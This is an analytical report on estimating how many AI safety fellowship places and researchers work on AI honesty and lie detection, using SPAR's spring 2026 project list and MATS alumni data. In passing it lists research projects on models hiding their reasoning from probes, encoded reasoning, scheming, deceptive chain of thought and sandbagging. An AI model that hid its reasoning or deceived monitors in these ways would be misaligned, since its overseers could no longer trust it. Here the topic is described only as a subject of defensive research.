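The paper uses 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, with more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers. The main experiments used two models from the Qwen3 family, which often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, which suggests they had the knowledge. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts. This rose to 73% after training on general examples of honesty that did not cover the censored subjects. To detect false answers, the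 team prompted each model to judge its own answers as though another model had written them, and this worked almost as well as using an uncensored model as the judge. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, needed less computation and were about as accurate on one of the two models. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability technique that breaks internal activity into separate features, did not clearly help draw out the facts. An interpretability researcher supervised the project, but its aim was honesty, and many of its best results came from prompting and training.

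These papers prove that streams with other labels produce honesty work, but they can't show how often, because they were chosen as examples of it. Five MATS fellows worked on the two papers that Nanda co-authored with Cywiński and Casademunt as lead authors. MATS says Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows, so at least 8% of them have done honesty work. The upper limit is unknown until someone classifies the other fellows' projects.

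An analyst could estimate the frequency by coding an old cohort twice, once from the descriptions published beforehand and once from the finished projects. If *n<sub>L</sub>* is the number of places at level *L* in a new cohort, and *p<sub>L</sub>* is the fraction of places at that level that turned into strict projects in the old one, then the expected number of strict projects, counted in places, is

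Σ<sub>L</sub> *n<sub>L</sub>p<sub>L</sub>*

where the sum includes places that got no honesty code at all. Take an invented cohort of 100 places, with 4 strict, 10 middle, 30 broad and 56 uncoded. If the fractions are 75%, 20%, 10% and zero, the expected total is 3 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 8, twice the strict count. Small fractions of large streams matter a great deal here, and these are the fractions that a reader of descriptions is least able to guess.

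### One label or several

Many of the overlaps arise because honesty is an aim, whereas interpretability is often a method. Recording aims and methods separately removes much of the difficulty of choosing a single category for each project. The Taboo project, for example, would have latent knowledge as its aim and interpretability as one of its methods.

Comparing the four areas still requires a single label for each place, because otherwise the shares add up to more than 100%. The best label is the project's main aim. "Interpretability" then covers projects meant to understand models for the sake of it or to improve the tools for doing so, and honesty projects that use those tools count as honesty. Labelling by method would make honesty look smaller and interpretability larger. Several labels per project are useful for measuring how much work touches on honesty at all. SPAR already allows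 several, but its labels for one project on detecting the internal signs of deception are alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, none of which identifies it as honesty work.

Streams with several aims can be counted whole or in fractions. If Evans's stream had five fellows (an invented number), whole counting would give honesty five places. Dividing them equally between the two headline aims would give 2.5, and dividing them among the five topics would give one. Whole counting can serve as an upper limit, but it gives more weight to streams that list many topics. Fractions are better for a central estimate, even though fellows are rarely spread evenly. The analyst should replace the fractions with actual assignments once they are known.

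### Coders and agreement

Even with an exact definition, people and procedures disagree about particular cases. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 of their examples by hand, judging whether a model had lied. Their automated pipeline, which uses a language model as a judge, agreed with the hand labels 86.4% of the time. Judging whether a model lied seems easier than judging what a research project is for.

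Two people should therefore code the same descriptions independently. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure when the category is rare, because they will agree on a great many projects that obviously have nothing to do with honesty. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected if each coder had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

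Suppose two coders read 100 projects and each marks 8 as strict, but only 4 of these are the same. They agree on those 4 and on the 88 that neither marked, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.92. Chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.85 (0.08² + 0.92²), so kappa is only 0.46. Both coders report a strict share of 8%, but they disagree on 8 of the 12 projects that at least one of them marked. If the coders use all three levels, weighted kappa is better, because confusing strict with middle is a smaller error than confusing strict with no honesty work.

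Coders should agree more often if they answer several narrow questions instead of choosing a level directly. Ren and colleagues found that asking an LLM judge directly whether a model's statement matched its belief was unreliable. Instead, they had the judge extract what the statement and the belief each implied about a specific fact, and a program compared the two. Coders can similarly record whether a project description lists lie detection as an aim, whether it lists deception as a subject, and what the project is meant to produce. These answers then determine the level, and when two coders disagree, they can see which answer caused it.

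Coders should also not see mentors' names, because a mentor's reputation can bias their decisions. A coder who knows of Marks's work on lie detection may read it into a vague description, and one who thinks of Nanda as an interpretability researcher may overlook an honesty project. The person preparing the texts should remove names, employers, biographies and the program's own labels. This will not always hide the source, since a stream called "Truthful AI" identifies its mentor's organization and suggests that the project is likely to count as honesty work.

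However, removing the biographies can hide honesty work. On the Anthropic page, lie detection appears only in Marks's biography, so a coder who read only the stream overview would find model organisms of deceptive alignment but no lie detectors. It is best to code the overview first without names, then again with the biographies restored. If the share of places coded as honesty work rises sharply on the second reading, the extra places depend on what particular mentors are known for, and the analyst should report both figures.

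## Counting one cohort, with SPAR's 137 projects as the example

SPAR's spring 2026 list is a good test for the three-level rule because it is public, complete, and briefly describes every project. SPAR gave each project between one and five subject tags. Counting tags is much quicker than reading 137 descriptions, and it gives a first estimate for the areas that have their own tags.

### What the tags show

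SPAR's project tags do not include one for honesty. Twenty projects have the tag "Evaluations". Interpretability has 25 projects, 19 with the tag "Mechanistic interpretability" (working out how a network computes its answers) and six with "Developmental interpretability" (studying how a model's internals change during training). "AI control" has 15 projects and "Scalable oversight" has two. "Chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, has six.

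Small choices change these numbers. SPAR has a separate tag called "Behavioral evaluation of LLMs", which appears on 15 projects, five of them also tagged "Evaluations". Including that tag raises the evaluations count from 20 projects to 30, ahead of interpretability.

The three areas also overlap. Their tags add up to 60 but cover only 48 projects, because 11 projects belong to more than one area.

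| Area | Projects with the tag | Projects with no tag from the other two areas | Total if shared projects are divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 18 | 21.3 |
| Evaluations | 20 | 13 | 16.3 |
| AI control | 15 | 6 | 10.3 |

The areas rank in the same order in every column, but AI control ranges from a third to three-fifths the size of interpretability because nine of its 15 projects also count toward another area.

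SPAR's own figures are close to these. When SPAR announced the round in December 2025, it listed 18 projects in mechanistic interpretability and 11 in biosecurity, while the list has 19 and 13. SPAR probably added a few projects after the announcement. It also reported about 58 projects in alignment, evaluations and control combined. On the list, 54 projects have at least one of those three tags, or 59 if behavioral evaluation is included.

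Some tags are odd. Two of the six projects under developmental interpretability are about making a model's calculations give the same results on different machines, which has little to do with understanding how the model learned. Without these two, interpretability would have 23 projects.

### The honesty projects

Under the three-level rule, the list has one project at the strict level, eight at the middle level and three at the broad level, so the cumulative counts are 1, 9 and 12.

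| Level | Project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Stress-testing honesty training | Tests how well honesty training helps to detect hidden goals and other deceptiveness |
| Middle | Pre-Emptive Detection of Agentic Misalignment via Representation Engineering | Looks for internal signs of deception and power-seeking, in order to stop harmful actions |
| Middle | Test how well LLMs can hide their thoughts from probes | Asks how worried people should be about models concealing their internal activity |
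| Middle | Encoded Reasoning | Studies how and why models might hide their reasoning |
| Middle | Disentangling Instruction-Following from Strategic Obfuscation in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning | Asks whether a model that conceals its reasoning is being deceptive or just obedient |
| Middle | Does Training Language Models on AI Safety Literature Lead to the Development of Dangerous Capabilities? | Asks whether reading about deception makes models more deceptive |
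| Middle | White-box scheming precursors | Looks for a more sensitive measure of scheming |
| Middle | Temporal Activation Monitors for AI Oversight | Looks for long-term planning that a model does not disclose |
| Middle | Developing control schemes for chain-of-thought monitorability | Studies written reasoning that seems faithful but is deceptive |
| Broad | Mapping the Belief-Action Gap in AI Agents | Measures mismatches between beliefs and behavior, with deceptive alignment as one thing to detect |
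| Broad | Sparse Geometry and Formal Verification for Interpretability | Builds general interpretability tools and would use them on "deceptive" features, among other things |
| Broad | Monitoring and Attributing Implicit Personalization in Conversational Agents | Studies what models assume about their users, with deception as one of the harms to reduce |

Two of the middle projects could count as strict, because each would produce a detector. But the one on agentic misalignment (harmful behavior by models that act on their own) is as much about power-seeking as about deception, and the one on temporal monitors would detect long-term planning whether or not the model had disclosed it. Counting both as strict would bring the strict count to 3.

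Two other projects narrowly miss the broad level. "Agentic Moral Alignment" would teach models moral principles through games, and its description mentions scheming only as one of the behaviors to test the method on. "Training Steering Vectors to Enhance Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness and Verbosity" would get models to write out more of their reasoning, but its description doesn't mention concealment. Including these two would bring the broad count to 14.

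Searching for keywords is a poor substitute for reading the descriptions. Only one title contains the word "honesty". A search of the full descriptions for words beginning with "decept" or "honest" finds nine projects, but it misses four of the 12 in the table, including the one on hiding thoughts from probes. It also picks up a project in which "radically honest" is just an example of a personality trait. A search for "belief" finds four projects, but one of them is about a coding agent and another is about how networks represent probabilities.

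### Comparing areas by the same rule

The strict count is 1 and 20 projects are tagged "Evaluations", but this doesn't mean that evaluations is 20 times as large. A project is in the strict count only if honesty is its stated aim, whereas it can have the evaluations tag for almost any connection with the subject. One of the 20 would forecast what evaluations will cost, and another would design policies to encourage companies to develop them.

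Evaluations also needs a strict criterion, such as a stated aim to build, improve or run tests of what models can do or tend to do. About 14 of the 20 tagged projects meet it. So do at least two projects without the tag, "Shutdown-Bench" and "Benchmarking In-Context Intent Inference", which would each produce a benchmark. SPAR put the first under AI control and alignment and the second under alignment. By the strict criteria, then, there are about 16 evaluations projects and one honesty project.

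The opposite error is worse. An advocate for honesty work could compare the broad count of 12 honesty projects with the strict count of 16 evaluations projects and conclude that the two areas are nearly the same size. Both counts are correct, but comparing them is meaningless because one is broad and the other is strict. The 12 should be compared with the broad count of evaluations projects, which is at least 30.

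Ten of the 12 honesty projects already have an evaluations, interpretability or control tag, so adding honesty as a fourth row to the table of tags would count those ten again. Assigning each project to one category by its main aim avoids this. For example, "White-box scheming precursors" would go under evaluations because it would produce a better measurement.

### What to divide by

The list includes projects on gene synthesis, the export of AI technology, legal personhood for AI systems and the fall of Japan's samurai. Whether these belong in the denominator depends on the question. A funder who wants to know how much of SPAR goes to honesty should divide by all 137 projects, but should leave out most projects like these when comparing honesty with other technical subjects.

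One way to do that is to keep only the projects with at least one technical safety tag, meaning alignment, either kind of evaluation, either kind of interpretability, AI control, chain of thought or scalable oversight. This leaves 77 projects, including all 12 honesty projects.

| Cumulative count | Share of all 137 projects | Share of the 77 technical projects |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: 1 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
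| Middle: 9 | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| Broad: 12 | 8.8% | 15.6% |

The same list can therefore give answers from under 1% to about 16%. Most of that range comes from the definition of honesty work, which changes the answer by a factor of 12, while the choice of denominator changes it by a factor of about 1.8. Someone who reads that "9% of SPAR projects" concern honesty needs to know both the definition and the denominator before comparing that figure with another.

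The count of technical projects used as the denominator is approximate. It includes a project on a constitutional right to "AI integrity", because that has the alignment tag, and leaves out one on the safety of agents that keep learning after release. Someone classifying the projects carefully might count 70 as technical, or 85. The broad share would then be 17% or 14%, so these borderline cases affect it much less than the choice between technical projects and all projects.

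When comparing rounds, it is safer to calculate the honesty share from technical projects only. SPAR accepted biosecurity projects for the first time in spring 2026. The 12 honesty projects are 8.8% of all 137 projects, but 9.7% if the 13 tagged as biosecurity are excluded. An analyst who used all projects could mistake the wider scope for a small decline in honesty research. The mix had already changed in the previous round, when SPAR raised the number of AI policy projects to more than 30, out of just over 80 (SPAR, 2025).

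Raw numbers can mislead in the opposite direction. SPAR described its spring 2026 round as about 50% larger than the one before, with the same admission bar for mentors. At that rate of growth, a subject could go from 8 projects to 12 without increasing its share of the total.

### Projects, mentors, places or hours

These figures count projects because SPAR lists projects. A forecast of new researchers needs the number of places, which can be very different from the number of projects.

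A few of SPAR's 137 projects offer a choice of topics, although Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". One offers mentoring on any topic close to a particular governance team's work, and another offers forty candidate ideas about AI's effects on what people know and believe.

Garg collected projects from SPAR, mentor streams from MATS, and entries from two other fellowships, and assigned research themes to each. This is a sensible way to survey what mentors offer, but a pooled count of entries would give MATS too little weight in a forecast of researchers, because a MATS stream can contain several projects while a SPAR entry is usually one project with one team.

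Counting mentors would show how many people are willing to supervise work on a subject, which is useful to a funder who wants to expand it. It would also keep a few mentors with many projects from dominating the count. Charles Martinet, who works on AI governance, had six projects on the spring list. Strict honesty work had one project and one mentor, Daniel Tan, whose attention was divided between that project and three others shared with co-mentors.

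The list does not include the number of places. SPAR lets mentors take as many fellows as they are excited about, or none. According to an older SPAR page for mentors, teams had no strict upper size limit and a team of one was allowed.

Averages from other rounds can be used to convert projects roughly into places. Kairos reported 80 projects and 309 fellows for fall 2025, or about 3.9 fellows per project. SPAR (2025) listed 46 projects and reported more than 160 fellows for spring 2025, or about 3.5 per project. If the 137 projects of spring 2026 had 3.9 fellows each, the round had about 530 fellows. If it had only 400, the minimum Kairos has advertised for a round, the average was 2.9. At 2.9 to 3.9 fellows per project, the one strict project would have three or four places, and the 12 broad ones would have between 35 and 46.

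The average number of fellows per project works reasonably well for estimating the size of 12 projects, but badly for one. In a round of 400 fellows, a strict project with one fellow would have 0.25% of the places, and one with ten would have 2.5%. Nobody outside the program can tell which is closer. Even SPAR did not predict its total very well. It expected to accept "over 200" fellows for fall 2025 and ended up with 309.

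Hours vary even more. According to the older mentor page, a project could receive anywhere from 5 to 100 hours of work a week from the whole team. Over 13 weeks that is 65 to 1,300 hours, so two projects that count equally could differ twentyfold in the amount of research done. Hours are the best unit for measuring training or output. Places are better for estimating how many people enter a field, provided that a fellow who works 5 hours a week is about as likely to stay as one who works 20. That seems doubtful, which is a reason to ask SPAR for data on hours as well.

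### Projects that never start

A listed project might also have no places. According to the older mentor page, a proposal doesn't commit the mentor to anything until they accept someone, and they may reject every applicant and cancel the project.

Comparing the number of projects listed with the number presented does not show how often projects are cancelled. For spring 2025, SPAR listed 46 projects and advertised its closing Demo Day with "45+" in one place and "40+" in another. For fall 2025, it listed about 80 and then advertised more than 90 at Demo Day. Some projects must have joined late, or some teams must have presented more than one piece of work. Either would hide any cancellations, so an analyst would have to track individual titles from one list to the other to count them.

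Cancellations barely change a large count but can reduce a small one to zero. Suppose one project in ten never starts, and honesty projects are cancelled at the same rate as the rest. The broad count of 12 would fall to about 11 on average, and the strict count of one would have a 10% chance of falling to zero.

### Counting the same people twice

SPAR often recruits mentors who are still fellows somewhere else. It looks for research experience like that of "a late PhD student or a MATS scholar". On the spring 2026 list, 11 of the 137 projects have at least one mentor who lists a MATS affiliation, and the total rises to 16 with those that list the Anthropic fellowship. Some of the 11 may involve MATS staff or former fellows. These projects include one of the middle honesty projects, on whether models that conceal their reasoning are being deceptive.

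Emil Ryd, for example, worked on the Taboo study as a MATS fellow, and SPAR then listed him as a mentor on two projects. An analyst who added MATS fellows to SPAR mentors to estimate how many new researchers the field has would count Ryd twice. Neither SPAR project was honesty work by the three-level rule, so the analyst might also put him in different research areas.

Counting only places avoids part of this problem, because a mentor does not fill a place in the project they supervise, but it still double-counts fellows who hold two places at once. An older SPAR guide set no official limit on how many projects a fellow could join, and an organizer would check on a fellow only if their commitments passed 30 hours a week. At 5 hours a project, a fellow could join six without prompting a check. If a program does not publish its fellows' names, an analyst would have to ask it for the number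 of distinct people.

Even with a perfect list of names, the counts from SPAR and MATS would not be fully independent. SPAR asks MATS fellows who want to mentor to propose projects close to their existing research. If MATS gives more places to interpretability one summer, some of those fellows may offer interpretability projects at SPAR the next spring. The two increases would then look like separate evidence of growth, although both came from one decision at MATS. This influence can last for years. According to MATS, Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, went on to mentor several cohorts in both programs.

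Some SPAR mentors went through MATS, so agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence of a trend than agreement between unrelated programs would be. An analyst could remove those mentors' projects from the SPAR count and see whether the trend remains.

### How much a change between rounds can show

If the coding is right, 12 of the 137 projects are broad honesty projects. That figure needs no margin of error, because a count of a complete list has no sampling error. Using two lists to infer that honesty work is growing does require one, because either list could easily have been different. A mentor might have been too busy to apply that season or might have proposed another topic.

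A count of one depends heavily on chance. Suppose that, over the long run, one proposal in 137 is a strict honesty project. A round of 137 would have none about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. So a funder who sees the strict count rise from one to two can't conclude that interest has doubled.

Larger numbers help less than one might expect. Suppose that honesty has 6 of 120 places in one cohort and 12 of 120 in the next. The usual test divides the difference between the two shares by the typical size of a difference due to chance:

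*z* = (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares in the two cohorts, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of places, and *p* is the share in both cohorts combined. The shares are 5% and 10%, and the combined share is 18 out of 240, or 7.5%. So

*z* = 0.05 / √[0.075 × 0.925 × (1/120 + 1/120)] = 0.05 / 0.034 ≈ 1.5

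Researchers usually want a *z* of about 2 before they treat a difference as more than chance. A *z* of 1.5 falls short, even though the number of places has doubled.

This calculation also wrongly assumes that each place gets its subject independently. Everyone on a SPAR project shares its subject, and the fellows in a MATS stream work on related projects, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. Accepting one mentor can therefore add several places in the same subject.

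Suppose that fellows always come in same-subject groups of three. Each cohort of 120 then contains only 40 independent choices, and honesty has gone from two groups to four:

*z* = 0.05 / √[0.075 × 0.925 × (1/40 + 1/40)] = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85

The doubling now amounts to two extra groups, which could mean just two more mentors. If honesty's underlying share had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 40% of the time by this formula. The formula is only approximate with so few groups, and an exact calculation gives 68%, compared with about 22% for ungrouped places.

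Real groups are not always so uniform. A general correction is to divide *z* by the square root of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of fellows in a group and ρ (rho) measures how alike their subjects are, from 0 for no more alike than any two fellows to 1 for identical. Groups of three with identical subjects give 3, as in the example. If ρ were 0.5, which might suit a MATS stream with a loose agenda, the correction would be 2 and *z* would be about 1.0. For SPAR, ρ is close to 1 and the average team in fall 2025 had 3.9 people, so the same doubling would have a *z* of only about 0.75.

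The same calculation can give the size of rise that would be convincing. If honesty started with 6 places out of 120 and every place were independent, it would need about 15 in the next cohort to reach a *z* of 2. With groups of three, it would need about 24, four times the original number. Few subjects grow that fast between two cohorts, so a forecaster will usually have to combine several, as a comparison of MATS cohorts over the years can do, and record who shared a mentor.

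## From fellowship places to working researchers

Most people who complete an AI safety fellowship appear to still be in the field a year or two later. A forecast of honesty research depends on how many still work on the subject they trained in, which is much less clear.

### Alumni surveys

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 replied (46%). Of these, 78% were doing alignment work: 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful.

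The 49% is the better figure for counting research jobs. Independent researchers are part of the field, but their position is often less secure. One of the alumni called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found living on short-term grants too stressful.

The survey also had a response rate of only 46%, which implies that about 85 of roughly 157 alumni did not reply. The true figure would be 36% if all of them had left alignment and 90% if none had. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

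The categories are also not clearly separated. MATS separately listed three alumni who had chosen "capabilities", two of whom replied too late for the main figures. One described the work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was working on startups meant to improve AI safety.

Later figures are similar but harder to interpret. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. By autumn 2026, it was giving 75% for alumni from before 2026. Both the group of alumni and the wording (now "alignment, transparency, and security") had changed, so the lower figure does not show that more people are leaving. MATS did not explain how it calculated either number.

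MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, 106 of which appear in an unsigned analysis. Its author warns that the survey was opt-in and attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni. The analysis is also inconsistent. Its summary says that 50% to 80% or more of respondents worked at AI safety organizations, but no cohort in its table is below 83%, and the average over all 106 people is about 95%. In the same table, about 81% work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. At least three-quarters of respondents would then have to work at both, which is possible only if most of them counted a lab as a safety organization. The survey is best left out of a forecast because of these problems and because the analysis has no data on research subjects.

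For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and ERA, and estimated that around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. This method does not depend on who answers a survey, but it covers only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to do so. Clay also had no formal definition of working in AI safety and describes the result as directional.

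None of these figures measures how many fellows keep working on the same subject. If 80% of honesty fellows stay in AI safety, the share still working on honesty could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

### Who stays in their subject

The closest public figure for how many fellows stay in research comes from one MATS stream. Neel Nanda says in a 2025 call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The seven are 14% of the 50, but this is a minimum for the share doing interpretability research, because Nanda did not count those at universities, nonprofits or smaller companies. Some of the 50 had also probably not finished their training.

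Short biographies on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* name both the mentor and the later work of several alumni.

| Fellow | Mentor at MATS | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger, in a stream on deceptive AI | Runs Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger | Runs Apollo Research |
| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger | A doctoral program, then alignment stress-testing at Anthropic |
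| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda | Leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Cody Rushing | Buck Shlegeris | AI control at Redwood Research |
| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth, then Nate Soares | AI policy advocacy, then the AI Futures Project |

MATS chose these people to advertise the program, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, but they do show how varied the moves are. Hoogland went from a stream on deception to developmental interpretability. Hobbhahn published on interpretability while at MATS, then decided that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and founded Apollo because nobody was building evaluations for it. Bloom stayed in interpretability, but Bloom's team has recently published on detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. That is close to honesty work, so a fellow may have moved toward honesty without leaving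 interpretability.

Some fellows change subject before the program properly begins. Nanda's stream starts with several weeks of online training for about 32 people, about eight of whom get places in the main research phase. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of those who didn't get a place found other MATS mentors. A count of places would record only the subjects of their new streams, even though they also had some interpretability training.

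Whether fellows keep working on honesty also depends on whether there are jobs. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organizations were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, which made them very selective and kept promising candidates out. If honesty has fewer senior researchers than interpretability, its fellows may be more likely to change subject, even if they would rather stay.

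### How to measure persistence

An analyst could measure persistence from public information, starting with a cohort that finished at least three years ago. The analyst would record what each fellow worked on during the program, then look up their main work 18 months and three years after it ended and classify it by the same rule.

Checking much earlier would give misleading results. MATS reported that about 75% of fellows continue into its extension, so many of them would still be working on the same project with MATS funding and would not yet have had to find a job in the subject.

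Job titles are of limited use for identifying who works on honesty. Dan Valentine, another former MATS fellow, is a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic, a title that would fit almost any subject. Papers are more informative. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of alumni publications with 584 entries to try to predict which applicants would go on to publish. If someone coded the papers by subject, the same tracker could show who had kept working on honesty.

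However, new papers take time to appear. In the tracker, 26 of 42 fellows from the summer 2024 cohort had at least one publication, compared with 12 of 87 from winter 2026, who had only had about six months to publish. Many of the first papers will also report work done during the fellowship, so it is better to count only projects that began after the program and to use more than one kind of evidence. For Emil Ryd, for example, a later paper suggests work on honesty, but the SPAR projects do not.

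Some fellows will be impossible to trace. The analyst should report them as unknown and calculate persistence twice, once assuming they all stayed in the subject and once assuming they all left.

Small samples are a bigger problem. If an analyst traces ten honesty fellows and finds that five still work on honesty, the estimate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Pooling several cohorts would narrow the interval, but the pooled sample would include people who looked for jobs in a very different market.

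### The entry share

Honesty gains researchers from its own streams and also from other streams, when fellows who trained in something else move into it. Let *s* be honesty's share of places, *p* its persistence, and *q* the chance that a fellow from another area moves into honesty. Then

effective entry share = *s* · *p* + (1 − *s*) · *q*

The result is "effective" because it counts fellows by where they end up rather than where they trained. Both *p* and *q* should cover only fellows who stay in AI safety. An analyst who measured them among all fellows needs to divide the result by the fraction who stay.

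The programs publish neither *p* nor *q*, so suppose *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.05. If honesty has 10% of places, its entry share is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If it has 5% of places, its entry share is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 7.25%. Halving honesty's share of places reduces its share of new researchers by only about a quarter, because people from other streams supply nearly half of the new honesty researchers when honesty has 10% of places and about two-thirds when it has 5%.

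Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumed *p* | Assumed *q* | Entry share with 10% of places | Entry share with 5% of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9.5% | 7.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 7.5% | 6.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 14.0% | 12.0% |

Although *q* is small, it can affect the forecast more than *p* does, because it applies to at least 90% of the fellows in these examples. When honesty work has 10% of places, raising *q* from 0.02 to 0.10 adds 7.2 percentage points to the entry share, while raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.8 adds only 5. A study that followed only honesty fellows would not measure *q*.

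The formula also understates disagreements about definitions. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.05, a twelvefold range in the share of places, like the one from SPAR's spring 2026 list, becomes roughly a twofold range in entry share. But a broader definition of honesty work would also raise *q*, because it would include more of the work other fellows go on to do. The analyst therefore has to measure *s*, *p* and *q* by the same definition.

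Forecasters also can't treat *p* as fixed if the number of places changes a lot. Suppose there are five honesty jobs for new researchers, and ten honesty fellows who all want one. At most half can stay in the subject. If a funder pays for 20 fellows and nobody creates more jobs, at most a quarter can stay, and the extra places add no honesty researchers. The extra places might still improve the quality of the people hired, or some of the fellows might start their own organizations.

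### From entry share to stock share

To estimate an area's share of all working researchers from its share of new entrants, an analyst also has to account for people who leave. In a hypothetical field of 600 researchers, 30 (5%) work on honesty. Over a year, 10% of the researchers in each area leave, so 540 remain, including 27 in honesty. Then 150 people enter, including 15 (10%) in honesty. The field now has 690 researchers, 42 of whom (about 6.1%) work on honesty.

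More generally, if *x* is the old stock share and *e* is the entry share, the new stock share is

*x* + *w*(*e* − *x*), where *w* = *E* / [(1 − *d*)*N* + *E*]

*N* is the number of researchers at the start of the year, *d* is the fraction who leave and *E* is the number who enter. *w* is therefore the fraction of researchers at the end of the year who are new. In the example, *w* is 150/690, or about 22%, so the stock share moves 22% of the way from 5% to 10%. If 150 people enter every year and the other assumptions hold, the share reaches about 7.4% after three years, roughly half of the way.

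This makes the effect of one year's places very small. Suppose that all 150 entrants are fellows, with *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.05 again. The field would have about 41 honesty researchers at the end of the year if honesty had 10% of the places, and about 38 if it had 5%. Halving the honesty places would therefore change the headcount by about three people, well within the error of most surveys.

New researchers change the makeup of a field more when they are a larger share of it, and AI safety has grown quickly. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Growth from 40 to 1,000 in eight years is about 50% a year. At that rate, and with 10% of researchers leaving each year, about 40% of those in the field at the end of any year would have joined that year. If 5% of existing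 researchers and 10% of new ones worked on honesty and lie detection, the overall share would rise from 5% to 7% in a year.

MATS has grown too. When it advertised its summer 2026 program, it reported 446 fellows over its first four years, and later in 2026 it reported a total of 631 participants. If programs keep growing faster than the rest of the field, recent places will become a better guide to the field's make-up.

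The lag between choosing a stream and taking a permanent job also matters more when the field is growing. This year's entrants reflect the places offered a year or two ago. A cohort of 150 fellows equals 25% of a field of 600 researchers. If the field grows by 50% a year, it will have about 1,100 researchers 18 months later, and the same cohort will equal about 14% of it. Dividing this year's places by this year's headcount therefore exaggerates how much the fellows will change the field, so the analyst should divide by the field's expected size when the fellows take jobs.

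The calculation assumes that people leave every area at the same rate. If honesty researchers left at 20% a year and everyone else at 10%, the example would end with 39 honesty researchers out of 687, or about 5.7%. The higher departure rate would cancel more than a third of the gain from new entrants.

### Other routes into the field

Not all new researchers come from fellowships. If *f* is the fraction of entrants who do, *e<sub>F</sub>* is the entry share among them and *o* is honesty's share of everyone else who enters, the overall entry share is

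*f* · *e<sub>F</sub>* + (1 − *f*) · *o*

If we assume that half of entrants come from fellowships and that honesty's share of the other entrants (*o*) is 5%, then a 9.5% share among entering fellows gives an overall share of 7.25%. Halving the number of fellowship places in honesty would lower the overall share only to about 6.1%.

There is no good current estimate of *f*. A 2023 Coefficient Giving survey suggests that many people were influenced by something other than a fellowship. It asked 329 people who were working, or likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name their four most important career influences. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that ran the survey, reports that 25% named a university group and 2% named MATS.

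The 2% can't be used as an estimate of *f*, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, and the respondents were neither a random sample nor all researchers. What influenced someone can also differ from how they entered the field. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, whose account appears in the same article, credits a Harvard student group with making AI safety seem worth working on. But he entered the field through a fellowship, since he then did MATS at Redwood and stayed there.

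After an undergraduate degree, Nanda spent a year on three research internships and then took a job at Anthropic rather than joining a fellowship like MATS. Working under Chris Olah there led Nanda to interpretability. A forecast based on fellowship places would have missed this hire, even though Nanda later trained dozens of fellows in interpretability. An experienced researcher who took up lie detection and began mentoring could likewise add much more than one person to the field.

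Doctoral programs are another route, but they overlap with fellowships. Of the 33 people Nanda listed from four recent cohorts, ten were doctoral students or had recently finished a doctorate. Some fellows start a doctorate afterward, as Treutlein did before joining Anthropic. Adding doctoral students to fellows would count these people twice. It would also mix people at very different stages, because a student who has just begun a doctorate on honesty may not enter the job market for years.

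Some people do more than one fellowship. Clay found that 12.4% of the people in the dataset had already completed another fellowship and 11.1% did another afterward. If the 12.4% applied generally, only about 131 of 150 places would go to people who were new to fellowships. The true number may be lower, since Clay suspects that people often leave less competitive programs off their LinkedIn profiles.

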